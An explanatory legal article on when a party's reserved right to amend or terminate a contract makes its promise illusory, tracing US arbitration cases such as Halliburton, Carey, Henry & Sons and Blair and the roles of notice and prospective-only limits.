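# Reserved rights to amend a promise: when prospective-only changes and notice keep it binding

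## Why a right to change the terms can undo a promise

Companies' standard contracts, such as employee handbooks, credit card agreements and website terms of service, tend to contain an amendment clause, which lets one party change or end the terms without the other's fresh consent. If this power has no limit, the company can drop any duty it dislikes, so American courts call its promise illusory. Many courts will still enforce the promise if the company can use the power only after notice and only for future events. A restriction that keeps a promise enforceable in this way is a saving limit (Texas courts say "savings clause").

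Most of the law on which limits keep a promise binding when one side can amend it comes from disputes between employers and employees over arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears a case instead of a court. A similar question now arises with developers of advanced AI systems, who publish safety frameworks but keep the right to revise them. These frameworks describe how the developers will test for and guard against severe risks from their models.

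### Consideration and the illusory promise

The usual starting point is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often cite it, though it is not a statute. Section 2 defines a promise as a display of intention to act, or to refrain from acting, that justifies the other person in thinking the speaker has made a commitment. It calls the speaker the promisor and the person addressed the promisee, as the extracts in the University of Toledo's *Contracts in U.S. Common Law* show. *Illusory Promises*, from Open Casebook's free online library of law teaching texts, gives the example "Give me $500 and I'll sell you my car", which commits the seller. Adding "if I feel like it" removes the commitment, because the buyer could no longer reasonably think the seller had made one.

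A promise is rarely enforceable without consideration, which is what each side gives or promises in exchange for the other's promise. Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* illustrates this with *Hamer v. Sidway*, an 1891 New York case. An uncle promised his nephew $5,000 for giving up drink, tobacco, swearing and playing cards or billiards for money until he turned 21. The nephew did so, but the uncle died without paying, and the court enforced the promise against his estate. The nephew had given consideration because he gave up things he had a legal right to do, at his uncle's request and in exchange for the promise, even though abstinence was probably good for him.

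A return promise can also serve as consideration, but only if it commits the person who makes it. Under section 77 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Formation* reprints, a promise that lets the promisor choose between alternative performances is consideration if each alternative would have been consideration on its own. It also qualifies if one alternative would have been consideration and there is a substantial possibility that events will eliminate those that would not before the promisor chooses. An offer to sell "my car or my motorcycle" for $500 therefore meets the test, but an offer to sell the car or keep it, as the seller prefers, does not, because nobody would pay the seller to keep the car.

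Chest of Books' *Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, a section of Samuel Williston's treatise on contracts, provides a rough way to measure the difference between a choice of performances and a choice not to perform. When a promisor with a choice of performances delivers none of them, damages are based on the least valuable one. A seller who promised either a car or a motorcycle owes damages on whichever is worth less. If the seller may also keep both, the damages fall to zero. The first Restatement put the point more bluntly in a comment that the court in *Andreoli v. Brown* quotes, saying that an apparent promise with optional performance "is in fact no promise".

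### How an amendment clause makes performance optional

Although few commercial documents contain the words "if I feel like it", an unlimited amendment clause has the same effect indirectly, because it lets a party amend away its own obligation.

Suppose an employer and an employee each promise to arbitrate any dispute, and the employer may change the terms at any time. The employer underpays her, and she files a demand for arbitration. The employer studies the claim, decides it would prefer court, and issues new terms that same day under which it no longer arbitrates wage claims. It then refuses her demand. She has no claim for breach because she agreed in advance to whatever changes the employer might make. If she had gone to court and the employer had preferred arbitration, it would have left the terms alone and held her to them. The employer can therefore choose the forum after it has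 seen the dispute. DeMichele and Bales, in *Unilateral-Modification Provisions in Employment Arbitration Agreements* (2006), note that judges also worry that an employer with this power might change the rules halfway through a hearing.

The Sixth Circuit's *Floss v. Ryan's Family Steak Houses, Inc.* (2000) is an early appellate ruling on the problem. (The numbered circuits are federal appeals courts, each covering a group of states.) Sharon Floss and Kyle Daniels applied for jobs at a restaurant chain that considered only applicants who signed an arbitration agreement with an outside company, Employment Dispute Services, Inc. (EDSI). The applicants promised to bring any dispute with the employer to EDSI, and EDSI promised to provide a forum. EDSI could change its rules and procedures without asking or telling the applicants.

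Both later sued the chain, Floss over wages and Daniels over alleged disability discrimination. One trial judge required Floss to arbitrate, while another refused to require it of Daniels. The appeal judges allowed both to stay in court. They accepted that EDSI had to provide some kind of arbitration, but found its promise illusory because it could decide for itself what kind. The two employees had therefore received no consideration for their own promises, and the chain could not enforce them.

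The power to amend in this case belonged to EDSI rather than the employer, although DeMichele and Bales describe it in a footnote as a case about an employer's amendment clause. That power covered only the rules of the arbitration, not whether arbitration would happen. The Sixth Circuit also had serious doubts about EDSI's neutrality but did not rest its decision on them. The same doubts arose in a later case against the same chain. According to *Ryan's Family Steak Houses v. Walker*, an account by Public Citizen, the advocacy group that helped represent the employees, the chain's fees made up 42% of EDSI's income. The appeals court again refused to enforce arbitration, partly because of structural bias, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

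The Tenth Circuit's *Dumais v. American Golf Corporation* (2002) is closer to a pure example of the problem. Teresita Dumais worked at a golf course in New Mexico. In July 1996 she signed a separate arbitration agreement, along with a form that bound her to an employee handbook with its own arbitration provision. The handbook had two conflicting amendment clauses. One let American Golf change anything except the arbitration provision and her at-will status (either side could end the job at any time). The other, on the page where employees signed, let it change anything except her at-will status.

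When the employee sued, she argued that American Golf had sweeping power to rewrite the terms, and the company argued that its power was narrower, each against its usual interest. Courts normally read an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it. Here that could have meant a narrow power, which would constrain American Golf in general, or a wide one, which would defeat it in this lawsuit. The judges chose the wide reading and held that an "unfettered right to alter the arbitration agreement's existence or its scope" makes the agreement illusory. The separate agreement did not help the company, because the handbook's own terms made the handbook the contract of employment.

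The opinion does not mention American Golf ever changing its arbitration provision. The judges considered the power as written in the documents, not how the company had behaved under it. They called the agreement illusory without deciding whether it lacked consideration. The Sixth Circuit's opinion explains more fully how an illusory promise relates to consideration.

In both cases, the company's empty promise released the employee from her own promise, but nobody made the company perform. This remedy helps someone who wants to get out of a bargain, but does little for a person who gave no promise in return and wants the company to keep its word.

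### Why most of the rulings concern arbitration

An employment contract usually has plenty of consideration, since one side works and the other pays. An arbitration agreement that an employee signs later may have very little, because the employer often gives only its own promise to arbitrate in return. If an amendment clause makes that promise illusory, the employee has received no consideration for agreeing to arbitrate.

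DeMichele and Bales give the example of *Piano v. Premier Distributing* (2004), from the New Mexico Court of Appeals. The employer argued that, in exchange for an employee's promise to arbitrate, it had promised to arbitrate too and had kept her on. The court rejected both arguments. The employer could still dismiss her at will after she signed, so keeping her on committed it to nothing. Its promise to arbitrate failed because it could change the terms without her approval or knowledge, as long as the change was in writing and the company's owner signed it.

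Other courts assess consideration differently. DeMichele and Bales report that a federal trial court in Connecticut accepted continued at-will employment as consideration but still declined to compel arbitration because the employer could revise the terms. In *Barker v. Golf U.S.A.* (1998), a federal appeals court applying Oklahoma law asked only whether the contract as a whole was supported by consideration. In *Hill v. PeopleSoft* (2005), the Fourth Circuit looked only at the arbitration agreement, found sufficient consideration there, and refused to consider a separate company policy that reserved a right to make changes without notice. American Golf had unsuccessfully sought much the same treatment for its separate agreement.

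The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 allows this variety. Section 2 makes arbitration agreements enforceable except on grounds that would undo any contract, and the Supreme Court has told judges to use ordinary state contract law to decide whether the parties formed an agreement. The Sixth Circuit therefore applied Kentucky and Tennessee law, and a court elsewhere may reach a different answer on similar words.

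Federal courts also presume in favour of arbitration, and American Golf relied on that presumption. The Tenth Circuit replied that the presumption applies to disputes about the scope of a valid agreement, but not to disputes about whether one exists. Employers sometimes try to have an arbitrator decide whether a valid agreement exists. In *Watson v. EnableUtah* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah left that decision to the judge, reasoning that the company's illusory promise meant the parties had never formed a contract. Critics object that courts in this line of cases treat arbitration agreements more harshly than other contracts, which the Act forbids.

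### The older rule on ending a contract by notice

The idea that a limit can save the promise is older than these cases, and it developed in ordinary commerce. The Eighth Circuit's *Laclede Gas Company v. Amoco Oil Company* (1975) is an example. Laclede, a gas utility, had an agreement to buy propane from Amoco for housing developments in Missouri. Only Laclede could cancel it. In 1973, after quarrels over a shortage and a price rise, Amoco announced that it was ending the agreement. Amoco argued, and the trial judge agreed, that Laclede's right to cancel left Laclede bound to nothing, so Amoco was not bound either.

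The appeals court reversed and ordered Amoco to keep supplying the propane. If Laclede could have cancelled immediately, at any time and for any reason, its promises would have been illusory. But the judges quoted Williston's view that even a slight restriction on a power to cancel is enough to keep a promise from being illusory, and that a requirement of written notice can be such a restriction. Arthur Corbin went further in another leading treatise, arguing that a power to cancel on a stated period of notice should never invalidate a contract for lack of consideration.

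Laclede's clause did more than require notice. Laclede could not cancel during the first year, could leave only on an anniversary of the first delivery, and had to give 30 days' written notice. The Eighth Circuit relied on all of these restrictions together. The broader proposition that notice alone is enough comes from the treatises the court quoted.

That proposition fits section 77 well. If a buyer can leave only on 30 days' notice, it must buy propane for at least 30 days. A supplier would bargain for that, so even the buyer's minimum performance counts as consideration.

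### What notice leaves open

When propane is supplied every day, a month's notice secures a month's sales. But a promise to arbitrate requires nothing until somebody brings a dispute, and that may not happen during the notice period.

Suppose the clause covering the employee underpaid on 3 March also required 30 days' notice of any change. The employer discovers a payroll error that affects hundreds of people. On 1 April it announces that from 1 May it will no longer arbitrate wage claims, including claims about earlier pay. Anyone who files in April still gets arbitration, but the employee files on 20 May and does not. The notice requirement delayed the change by a month, which is little help to someone who has not yet noticed that she was underpaid.

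If a change can apply only to events after it takes effect, the March underpayment stays under the March terms no matter when she files. This limit can fit the second route in Section 77, because a dispute may arise before the employer amends, and the employer can then no longer escape its promise for that dispute. But a prospective-only limit doesn't give employees any warning. An employer could announce new terms on Monday night and apply them to whatever happens on Tuesday, before anyone has had time to object or look for another job. The clause that the Texas Supreme Court upheld in *In re Halliburton* (2002) contained both a prospective-only limit and a notice requirement.

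In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), the Fifth Circuit distinguished the lack of a notice window from the power to amend retroactively, quoting an earlier ruling that listed them as separate signs that an agreement may be illusory. The central issue in *Carey* was retroactivity. The judges used the term for a change that takes arbitration away from an employee who has already tried to invoke it.

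That definition protects fewer people than it may seem to, because a claim goes through stages. Our employee has an *accrued* claim from 3 March, when she was underpaid, whether or not anyone has noticed. If she writes to the payroll department on 14 April, she also has a *known* claim once the employer receives her letter, because the amending party then has actual notice of it. It becomes a *filed* claim when she starts the arbitration on 20 May.

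If the clause protects only filed claims, the employer can read her letter in April and change the terms before she files. A clause that protects known claims would prevent that, but an employer that had found its own payroll error could still change the terms for all the colleagues who had not yet complained. Only a clause that protects accrued claims would cover them too. Two courts can therefore both require changes to be prospective-only and still disagree about whether this employee has a claim left to arbitrate on 1 May.

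## In re Halliburton (Texas, 2002) and the test later courts drew from it

Texas courts, and federal courts applying Texas law, usually begin with *In re Halliburton* (2002), in which the Texas Supreme Court upheld an arbitration programme that the employer could amend or end without its employees' consent. Over the next fourteen years, other judges turned the court's one-paragraph explanation into a list of requirements. Halliburton's programme would fail the strictest version of that list, judged by the terms the court quoted.

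### The foreman who stayed on

James Myers had worked at will for Brown & Root Energy Services, a Halliburton subsidiary, for about thirty years. In November 1997 Halliburton notified all its employees that it was adopting a dispute resolution programme that made binding arbitration the only way to settle disputes between them and the company. Anyone who kept working after 1 January 1998 would be accepting the programme. Myers received the notice, looked at it briefly and kept working. Later in 1998 the company demoted him from general welding foreman, citing "a lack of interpersonal skills". Myers believed the real reasons were his race and age, and in October 1999 he sued under the Texas statute against employment discrimination.

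The trial judge refused to send the case to arbitration and the court of appeals would not intervene, but the Texas Supreme Court did. Chief Justice Phillips, writing for eight of the nine justices, first considered whether Myers had agreed to the programme. Under *Hathaway v. General Mills* (1986), a Texas employer that changes the terms of at-will employment must prove that it gave unequivocal notice of definite changes and that the employee accepted them. An employee who knows of the changes and keeps working has accepted them as a matter of law. Myers said he had not understood the papers, but this did not matter because they stated plainly that both sides were giving up jury trials over employment matters.

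His agreement still needed consideration, and the court of appeals had found none. It relied on *Light v. Centel Cellular* (1994), a Texas Supreme Court case about a covenant not to compete, which is an employee's promise not to work for rivals after leaving. Some of the employer's promises in *Light* lasted only as long as the employee kept her job. The Texas Supreme Court had called those promises illusory because the employer could escape them by dismissing her, while her own promise bound her whether she stayed or left.

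Phillips accepted *Light* as good law but held that it did not apply. Myers had accepted the programme by continuing to work, but the programme did not depend on his staying employed. Once he reported for work after 1 January, he and Halliburton each had to arbitrate their disputes, even if he had quit or been fired shortly afterwards.

### What the two protective terms covered

Halliburton had kept the right to modify or discontinue the programme, which might have given it another way to avoid its promise to arbitrate. Phillips answered this objection by quoting two of the programme's terms. Under the first, "no amendment shall apply to a Dispute" of which Halliburton "had actual notice on the date of amendment". Under the second, termination "shall not be effective until 10 days after reasonable notice" and would not apply to "Disputes which arose prior to the date of termination". He concluded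 that Halliburton therefore "cannot avoid its promise to arbitrate by amending the provision or terminating it altogether".

The termination term gives more protection than the amendment term. Halliburton had to give ten days' notice before terminating the programme, and termination could not affect any dispute that had already arisen. The quoted amendment term required no advance notice and protected only disputes the company already knew about.

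In the earlier example, the employee is underpaid on 3 March and her employer first hears about it on 14 April. Suppose the employer gives ten days' notice and ends the whole programme on 1 April. Her claim probably stays in arbitration because the underpayment came first, though a dispute might be said to arise only when two people start to disagree. Now suppose the employer instead amends the programme on 1 April, with immediate effect, to exclude wage claims, which ends arbitration for those claims just as a termination would. The employer had no notice of her claim on that date, so the amendment applies to her and she loses her right to arbitrate.

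Timing can also make it unclear whether an amendment applies. If the employer adopts the amendment on 1 April to take effect on 1 May, and her letter arrives in between, she keeps arbitration only if the "date of amendment" means the later day. Or the employer may find the payroll error itself in March, before anybody complains. It then knows the facts and can estimate what several hundred arbitrations would cost, but it is doubtful whether it has "actual notice" of a "Dispute". The court did not have to decide that in Myers's case.

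The court's conclusion is too broad if it covers every accrued claim, but it is right about known claims, and that may have been enough to decide the case. The main danger of an unlimited amendment clause is that the company can look at a particular dispute and then pick the forum that suits it. An employer that has never heard of a claim can't do that, at least not claim by claim. A complaint that reached Halliburton before it amended would leave it bound for that dispute, which can be enough under section 77 of the Restatement. The promise can therefore be real without covering every employee who has been wronged. New Mexico's courts later refused to enforce the same company's programme.

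An amendment could also hurt employees without ending arbitration. When Myers argued that the programme was unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, the Texas court pointed to several generous terms. Halliburton paid all the costs of an arbitration except a $50 filing fee, and offered up to $2,500 for an employee to consult a lawyer. But Halliburton could modify the programme, so it could withdraw these benefits, as well as the right to arbitrate, for any claim it did not yet know about.

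### From one paragraph to three requirements

The Texas Supreme Court later upheld other companies' agreements with similar limits. *In re AdvancePCS Health* (2005) involved an agreement between a management company and its member pharmacies, with a 30-day notice period and a savings clause. *In re Odyssey Healthcare* (2010) involved an employer's injury plan with 14 days' notice. The Odyssey plan barred any change to arbitration for an injury that had already occurred, which protects accrued claims and so goes further than Halliburton's amendment term. Because these agreements both required notice and limited retroactive changes, the court never had to decide whether one of those limits would be enough on its own.

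The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has considered clauses with far fewer limits on amendment. In *Morrison v. Amway* (2008), the company's distributors had promised to follow its rules of conduct as Amway amended and published them, and the rules included arbitration. Amway could abolish arbitration even for disputes it already knew about. The court refused to enforce the arbitration agreement because it had no "*Halliburton* type savings clause".

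The Fifth Circuit took the same view in *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012). John Carey, a former sales representative, brought a class action over unpaid overtime, and the company invoked the arbitration policy in its employee handbook. The form he had signed gave 24 Hour Fitness "the right to revise, delete, and add to the employee handbook" and said it would communicate any revisions "through official written notices" approved by its chief executive or someone the chief executive chose. The clause had no waiting period and no exception for existing disputes.

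24 Hour Fitness argued that a clause that doesn't mention retroactive changes should not be read to allow them. Judge Prado replied that the Fifth Circuit had already read such silence as allowing them in *Morrison*, and again in *Torres v. S.G.E. Management* (2010). The company also argued that it could not change anything alone, since a revision would bind an employee only after he had received notice and accepted it by staying on the job. Prado answered that the Texas court in *Halliburton* had found notice and acceptance first and only then considered whether the promise was illusory. That second step would have been pointless if notice and acceptance had settled the matter.

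Prado added that even ten days' notice might not help, since an employer could still escape arbitrating claims already in progress unless something prevented changes from applying to them. Quitting would not help either, because nothing in the documents suggested that an employee who resigned on hearing of an amendment could stop it from applying to an earlier dispute. This part of the opinion is persuasive, but Prado went too far when he wrote that the Texas court's analysis had dealt "exclusively" with the savings clause against retroactive changes. The relevant paragraph of that analysis also quotes the ten days' notice.

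Two years later the Fifth Circuit read the same paragraph as a set of conditions. In *Lizalde v. Vista Quality Markets* (2014) a meat-cutter had slipped and fallen at work, and he wanted to keep a claim under the federal law on employee benefits out of arbitration. Judge Jolly wrote that a power to terminate does not make an arbitration agreement illusory so long as it:

- extends only to prospective claims;
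- applies equally to the employer's and the employee's claims;
- requires advance notice to the employee before termination takes effect.

Jolly cited only *Halliburton* for this list. Neither of the terms that Phillips quoted requires the power to apply equally to both sides' claims, although he did stress that Myers and Halliburton both had to arbitrate. Vista's agreement met every condition. It let the company terminate only "prospectively", after ten days' notice, and not for claims "which accrued or occurred" beforehand. The panel therefore enforced it without having to decide what would happen if a condition were missing.

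In *Nelson v. Watch House International* (2016), a trial judge had sent Michael Nelson, a former employee, to arbitration and dismissed his lawsuit. Chief Judge Stewart's panel disagreed because the agreement had no savings clause requiring advance notice. The panel treated Jolly's earlier description of a safe clause as a list of requirements, so an employer that missed one could not enforce its arbitration agreement.

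Courts do not read every item on the checklist literally; equal application, for instance, does not require identical duties. In *Henry & Sons Construction v. Campos*, Justice Rodriguez (2016) pointed to an earlier Texas ruling that upheld an agreement letting only the employer keep certain requests for injunctions out of arbitration. In July 2025, a federal court reached a similar result in *Thompson v. Buzbee*, which involved a legal services contract. According to *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Haynes Boone, the court held that the arbitration clause would not be illusory under Texas law even if it was one-sided.

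"Prospective claims" is more troublesome, because it could mean claims over later events or claims that nobody has filed yet. Vista's clause protected accrued claims, while Prado defined retroactivity using an employee who had already tried to invoke arbitration. Rodriguez described the standard *Halliburton* guarantee as protecting arbitrations already filed. That is narrower than the terms in *Halliburton*, under which an amendment could not affect known disputes and termination could not affect disputes that had already arisen. A lawyer who drafted a clause from her description could omit most of the protection Halliburton's employees had.

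### One limit without the other

The judges in *Henry & Sons* split on a question that the earlier cases had mostly avoided. Henry & Sons Construction had opted out of the Texas workers' compensation scheme and required its employees to arbitrate injury claims. Pablo Campos signed an acknowledgement of the policy in August 2013, was hurt at work in 2014 and sued in 2015. The trial judge refused to compel arbitration, and the company appealed to the intermediate state court in Corpus Christi.

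The policy dealt with amendment and termination separately, much as Halliburton's had. The company had to give at least 30 days' notice to terminate the policy, and termination would not affect claims based on earlier events. If the company revised the policy, employees would receive a copy showing the effective date and sign for it. Revisions would apply only to claims "based upon actions or events that occur following the effective date", and not to any arbitration already under way. The policy did not require advance notice of a revision.

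The company argued that the 30 days also applied to revisions. Rodriguez, for herself and one colleague, disagreed because the notice period was in the section on termination and the company had worded its powers to revise and to terminate differently. She read the section on revisions as allowing the company to hand out the new policy on the day it took effect, or even afterwards.

She then considered whether the limit to future events could save the agreement by itself. She acknowledged that the Texas Supreme Court had never set out the minimum for a savings clause, and that few courts had seen an agreement with only one of the two limits. Most of those courts had refused to enforce it. Her examples of agreements that promised some form of notice but allowed retroactive changes included *Carey*, *Torres* and *Morrison*. For the reverse case, she cited *In re Lucchese* (2010), in which the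 El Paso Court of Appeals rejected an agreement that exempted all past injuries from changes but did not guarantee prior notice. She adopted the Fifth Circuit's list from *Nelson* and held that a power to modify or terminate must be subject to both limits.

Jolly's list had required notice "before termination is effective". When Rodriguez quoted the list, she added "or modification" in square brackets. The addition has a decent reason behind it, because a company that can amend the list of claims it will arbitrate can use amendments to escape its promise. Her own court had made that point in *In re C & H News* (2003), where the employer's power over its handbook let it "pick and choose" which claims to arbitrate. But the addition also extended the notice requirement to amendments, and the terms quoted in *Halliburton* did not require notice of those. Halliburton's programme had the same gap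 as the Henry & Sons policy, so on Rodriguez's reasoning the leading Texas case should have been decided the other way.

Justice Perkes dissented, and came close to saying this. He wrote that the Henry & Sons policy resembled Halliburton's and if anything gave employees more, since it required 30 days' notice of termination instead of ten. He thought advance notice of a revision was unnecessary as long as neither side could avoid its promise to arbitrate, and neither could, because revisions applied only to later events. If the company had sued Campos, it could not have stopped him from insisting on arbitration. Justice Perkes drew support from *AdvancePCS* and from *In re Polymerica* (2009), in which the Texas Supreme Court upheld a termination clause that required notice and applied only prospectively. Neither case settles whether a revision needs advance notice, because both agreements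 required some notice, and the one in *AdvancePCS* included a 30-day period.

Rodriguez also suggested that the words "actions or events" might include the filing of an arbitration request, in which case the policy protected only filed claims. She found support in the next sentence of the policy, which exempted arbitrations already under way. This reading is strained, because a claim for a workplace injury is based on the injury, and filing is only how the claimant starts to pursue it. The reading matters because the majority went on to describe the choice of forum, in words borrowed from an earlier case, as "a race between employer and employee". That description fits a clause that protects only filed claims, since an employer that hears of an injury on Monday can change the policy before the employee files on Wednesday. If the date of the injury decides which policy applies, the employer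 learns of the accident too late to change the policy for that claim.

The dissent therefore has the stronger argument on whether the promise was illusory. On the ordinary reading of the policy, no revision could have affected Campos's claim once he was hurt. He avoided arbitration because the company could still change the policy without notice for other people's future injuries. Advance notice has some value, since without it the company could revise the policy the day after an employee signed and would have been bound for only one day. That makes a clause with notice fairer, but it doesn't show that the company promised nothing, and *Halliburton* itself did not require advance notice of an amendment.

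A cautious Texas employer will still include both limits, for amendments as well as terminations. The majority opinion is the court's ruling, *Lucchese* supports the same approach, and thirty days' notice is easy to give.

### Keeping the amendment clause away from the promise

Employers have also avoided the test by showing that the power to amend did not apply to the arbitration agreement. The main example is the Texas Supreme Court's *In re 24R, Inc.* (2010). Frances Cabrera had worked for The Boot Jack for about fifteen years and signed arbitration agreements in 2003, 2004 and 2005. In 2007 her doctor told her to eat all her meals before 6 pm because of a medical condition. The Boot Jack dismissed her about four months later, and she sued for age and disability discrimination.

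The arbitration agreement had no savings clause. Cabrera argued that it needed one because The Boot Jack's employee manual let the company modify or abolish any personnel policy. As Graham (2010) explains in *Texas Supreme Court Holds Arbitration Agreement Does Not Require Savings Clause*, the court held that the manual was a separate document which imposed no contractual duties. The manual expressly disclaimed any "contractual commitments". Employers usually include such disclaimers to avoid being bound by their handbooks, but here it helped the company enforce the arbitration agreement. The agreement also did not incorporate the manual, and although the manual mentioned the agreement, that did not make the agreement subject to the company's power to amend its policies.

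*Lizalde* shows that a termination clause can be confined to its own document even if that document is part of a larger contract. Vista also had an injury benefit plan that it could terminate without limit, and the trial judge had applied that power to the arbitration agreement. Jolly was willing to assume that the two documents formed a single contract, but the arbitration clause gave a right to terminate "this Agreement", and the benefit clause a right to terminate "this Plan". Applying the broader power to the arbitration agreement would have made Vista's limits on terminating it pointless.

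Putting the arbitration policy in a separate document isn't always enough, either. In *Weekley Homes v. Rao* (2011), the employer said its four-page dispute resolution policy was a separate and fully valid document with no modification language of its own. The Dallas Court of Appeals still applied the handbook's modification language to it, according to Disputing's *Dallas COA Holds Arbitration Clause Illusory and Unenforceable*. In *J.M. Davidson v. Webster* (2003), the arbitration promise and a right to "abolish or modify any personnel policy" were on the same page. The Texas Supreme Court could not tell whether the arbitration promise counted as a personnel policy, and held the agreement ambiguous.

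The court considered this problem again in *In re Whataburger Restaurants LLC* (2022). Yvonne Cardwell, a dishwasher in El Paso, sued in 2013 after a heavy object fell from a shelf onto her head. Whataburger's arbitration policy was part of its 51-page handbook, and she had initialled a statement that the company could change or delete the handbook's provisions "at any time with or without notice". But the policy itself barred Whataburger from amending it unilaterally "once the facts giving rise to the legally recognized claim or dispute have occurred", and required 30 days' written notice of any amendment to all employees.

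Chief Justice Hecht held that the policy's own terms governed. The handbook's introduction stated that the handbook was not a contract, but it exempted the arbitration policy from that statement and provided that the policy would change only under its own amendment clause. The acknowledgement form also listed and treated the two documents separately. Cardwell had conceded that the policy, read alone, was not illusory, so the holding disposed of her main argument. She also argued that the duty to arbitrate depended on her continued employment. The court rejected that argument for the same reason as in *Halliburton*, and the policy expressly stated that the duty outlasted the job. By then the parties had spent nine years litigating where the case should be heard, without a hearing on her injury claim.

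Hecht described Halliburton's restrictions as similar to Whataburger's, but they are only loosely similar. Whataburger's policy protected accrued claims from amendment, while Halliburton's amendment term protected known claims. In a footnote, he accurately described Halliburton's terms, including that the ten days' notice applied only to termination. He did not mention the Fifth Circuit's three conditions or *Henry & Sons*, and because both limits were present, he did not need to decide whether one would be enough.

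Even Whataburger's clause may leave accrued claims open to amendment. It barred unilateral amendment of those claims "in the absence of mutual consent", but the same policy treated any employee who stayed for 30 days after written notice of an amendment as having consented. An employee who was hurt in March, received notice in April and was still at work in June might therefore have agreed to new terms for her March injury just by continuing to work. The court quoted both provisions but did not discuss how one affects the other.

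The agreement in *Doggins v. Ruiz Food Products*, a federal trial ruling from Texas in November 2025, gave the company no express right to modify or abolish it and survived the end of the employment. Volker (2025) reports in *Arbitration in the Fifth* that the judge held the agreement was not illusory and sent the case to arbitration. In *Carey*, Prado had distinguished an earlier Texas case on the same ground, because that employer had not expressly reserved a right to amend. An employer therefore needs saving limits only if it reserves a power to amend, and one that reserves a broad power without them may lose the whole agreement. An employer with no amendment clause can still change its terms under *Hathaway* by giving its at-will employees notice of the new ones and treating their continued work as acceptance.

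## Blair v. Scott Specialty Gases (Third Circuit, 2002): written notice and acceptance by staying

Texas courts accept that an employee who keeps working has agreed to her employer's new terms, but they decide separately whether the employer's promise was illusory. In *Blair v. Scott Specialty Gases*, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, relied partly on that kind of acceptance to decide that the employer's promise was not illusory. It found the promise to arbitrate binding even though the amendment clause had no waiting period and no express protection for past claims.

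### The plant manager and the 1998 handbook

Diane Blair joined Scott Specialty Gases in January 1995 and became plant manager at its medical products division in 1997. In February 1998 Scott gave all its employees an updated handbook that required arbitration of any dispute arising from their employment, including any claim Scott might bring against them. Blair had to get everyone in her division to sign a form acknowledging the handbook. She signed her own on 27 February, confirming that she had read the arbitration provision and agreed to it.

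Blair resigned on 24 March 1999. As Judge Sloviter (2002) recounts in *Blair v. Scott Specialty Gases*, she alleged that a vice-president had told her at her first interview that he would rather employ a man, and that he later belittled her suggestions in meetings and commented on her appearance. She sued for sex discrimination and harassment in July 2000, and Scott argued that she had to arbitrate.

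The form Blair had signed contained the amendment clause. Only Scott's Executive Committee could change the handbook, and only in writing. Scott would give her a copy of "any material changes", and she would be "deemed to have accepted these changes" if she remained employed after that.

The clause set no waiting period, so Scott could treat the employee as having accepted a new arbitration policy on the day she received her copy. The clause also had no exception for claims over earlier events. It would therefore have failed the test the Fifth Circuit later applied in *Nelson*.

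### How the two courts answered her

Blair relied on *Floss* to argue that Scott's promise was illusory because Scott could change the handbook. Judge Newcomer (2000) rejected the argument in the trial court's ruling in *Blair v. Scott Specialty Gases*. He pointed to courts that had enforced agreements only the employer could change, as long as the employer had to give notice. Scott had promised to put changes in writing and to give Blair a copy of material ones, which she could accept by staying in her job. He inferred that "presumably she could reject these changes by resigning from Scott". Scott therefore had to arbitrate all its claims with her unless she accepted a change that released it. In *Floss*, by contrast, the arbitration provider could change its rules without the employees' consent and choose what kind of forum to provide.

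On appeal, Sloviter and her two colleagues agreed that the promise was binding. She wrote that Scott and Blair had each promised to arbitrate, which was enough consideration. Blair also argued that keeping her in her job was not consideration. Sloviter did not have to decide that question, but in a footnote she called the argument "questionable".

Sloviter found Scott's power to amend "much more confined" than that of the provider in *Floss*, because Scott had to put a material change in writing, give employees a copy and let them accept by continuing to work. She also rejected Blair's description of the power as unilateral. In her view, Scott's unilateral power was "limited to non-material changes", and a power to rewrite the arbitration agreement at will was unlikely to count as non-material. She cited a dictionary definition of "material" in support.

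Sloviter did not repeat Newcomer's point about resigning, but her argument depends on a similar one. Any two parties can agree to change their contract, and nobody thinks this makes their original promises illusory. If a material change to Scott's handbook required Blair's agreement, Scott was in the same position as any other party to a contract.

The clause did not quite require her agreement. It provided that an employee who stayed had accepted the change, but not that the change would fail if she did not accept. Scott could have argued in a later case that the committee's written decision changed the handbook for everyone, and that handing out copies was a separate duty. Newcomer resolved this doubt in the employee's favour with the word "presumably". The Tenth Circuit faced a similar doubt in *Dumais* the same year, but it read the employer's power broadly, and the agreement failed.

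Blair would have had to pay half of the arbitrators' fees. The Third Circuit reversed Newcomer's decision on the fees and sent the case back for evidence on what arbitration would cost and whether she could afford it.

### What acceptance by staying protects

Suppose the employee who was underpaid on 3 March worked under Scott's clause and left on 20 March. On 1 April the employer issues written terms that take all wage claims out of arbitration, including claims about earlier pay. On the courts' reading, those terms can't bind her, whether or not the employer knew about the underpayment, because she has left the job and can't accept them by staying. Under Halliburton's amendment term, which protected only disputes the company already knew about, she could have lost the right to arbitrate if the employer didn't know.

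This is the best defence of *Blair*, although neither judge spelled it out. A dismissed employee is in the same position as one who resigns, so the employer cannot escape a dispute over the dismissal by amending the promise after the employee has gone. Blair had been gone for sixteen months when she sued. An employer that makes this promise runs a real risk of having to keep it, and that risk should be enough under section 77 of the Restatement.

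An employee who is still at work on 1 April is in a much worse position. She accepts the new terms by continuing to work after she receives them. If they cover claims about earlier pay, she loses the right to arbitrate the March underpayment. Complaining in March would not have helped, because Scott's clause had no exception for known claims, or even for filed ones. She can keep her right to arbitrate only by resigning when she sees the new terms.

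Changes short of abolishing arbitration raise the same problem. Scott's 1998 terms gave an employee one year to request arbitration. Scott argued that Blair had missed this deadline, and Sloviter left that question to the arbitrator. If Scott had later shortened the deadline to three months, any employee who stayed would have accepted that change too.

A defender of *Blair* could reply that neither judge said a change could apply to earlier events, and that a court might read the clause as covering only later ones. But the Fifth Circuit refused to read silence that way in *Carey*. Even if silence means that changes are prospective-only, an employer can write the new terms to cover past events and wait for employees to accept them.

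*Hoover v. Cleo AI, Inc* (Mehalchick, 2026) shows how this can work in a consumer case. Users of a cash-advance app sued in Pennsylvania in 2023 over its fees. In 2025, while the case was pending, two of the plaintiffs opened the app again and clicked "I agree" on updated terms that required arbitration of "any past, present, or future dispute". They had 60 days to opt out by email and did not. Judge Mehalchick held that both had to arbitrate. A third plaintiff stayed in court because he had only seen an earlier screen, which did not explain what would count as agreeing.

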